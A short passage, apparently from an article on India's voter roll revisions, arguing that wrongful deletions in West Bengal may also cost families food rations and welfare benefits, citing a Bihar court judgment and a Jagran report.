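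The harm may also extend beyond voting. In the Bihar judgment, Kant reasoned that removing someone over doubts about their citizenship affects only their place on the roll and their right to vote. In November the Court asked West Bengal's government to respond to allegations that deleted voters were being denied food rations and welfare benefits, according to a Hindi-language report by Jagran (2026). If the allegations are true, a wrong flag can deprive a family of food rations as well as a vote, which greatly strengthens the case for checking each flag before acting on it.
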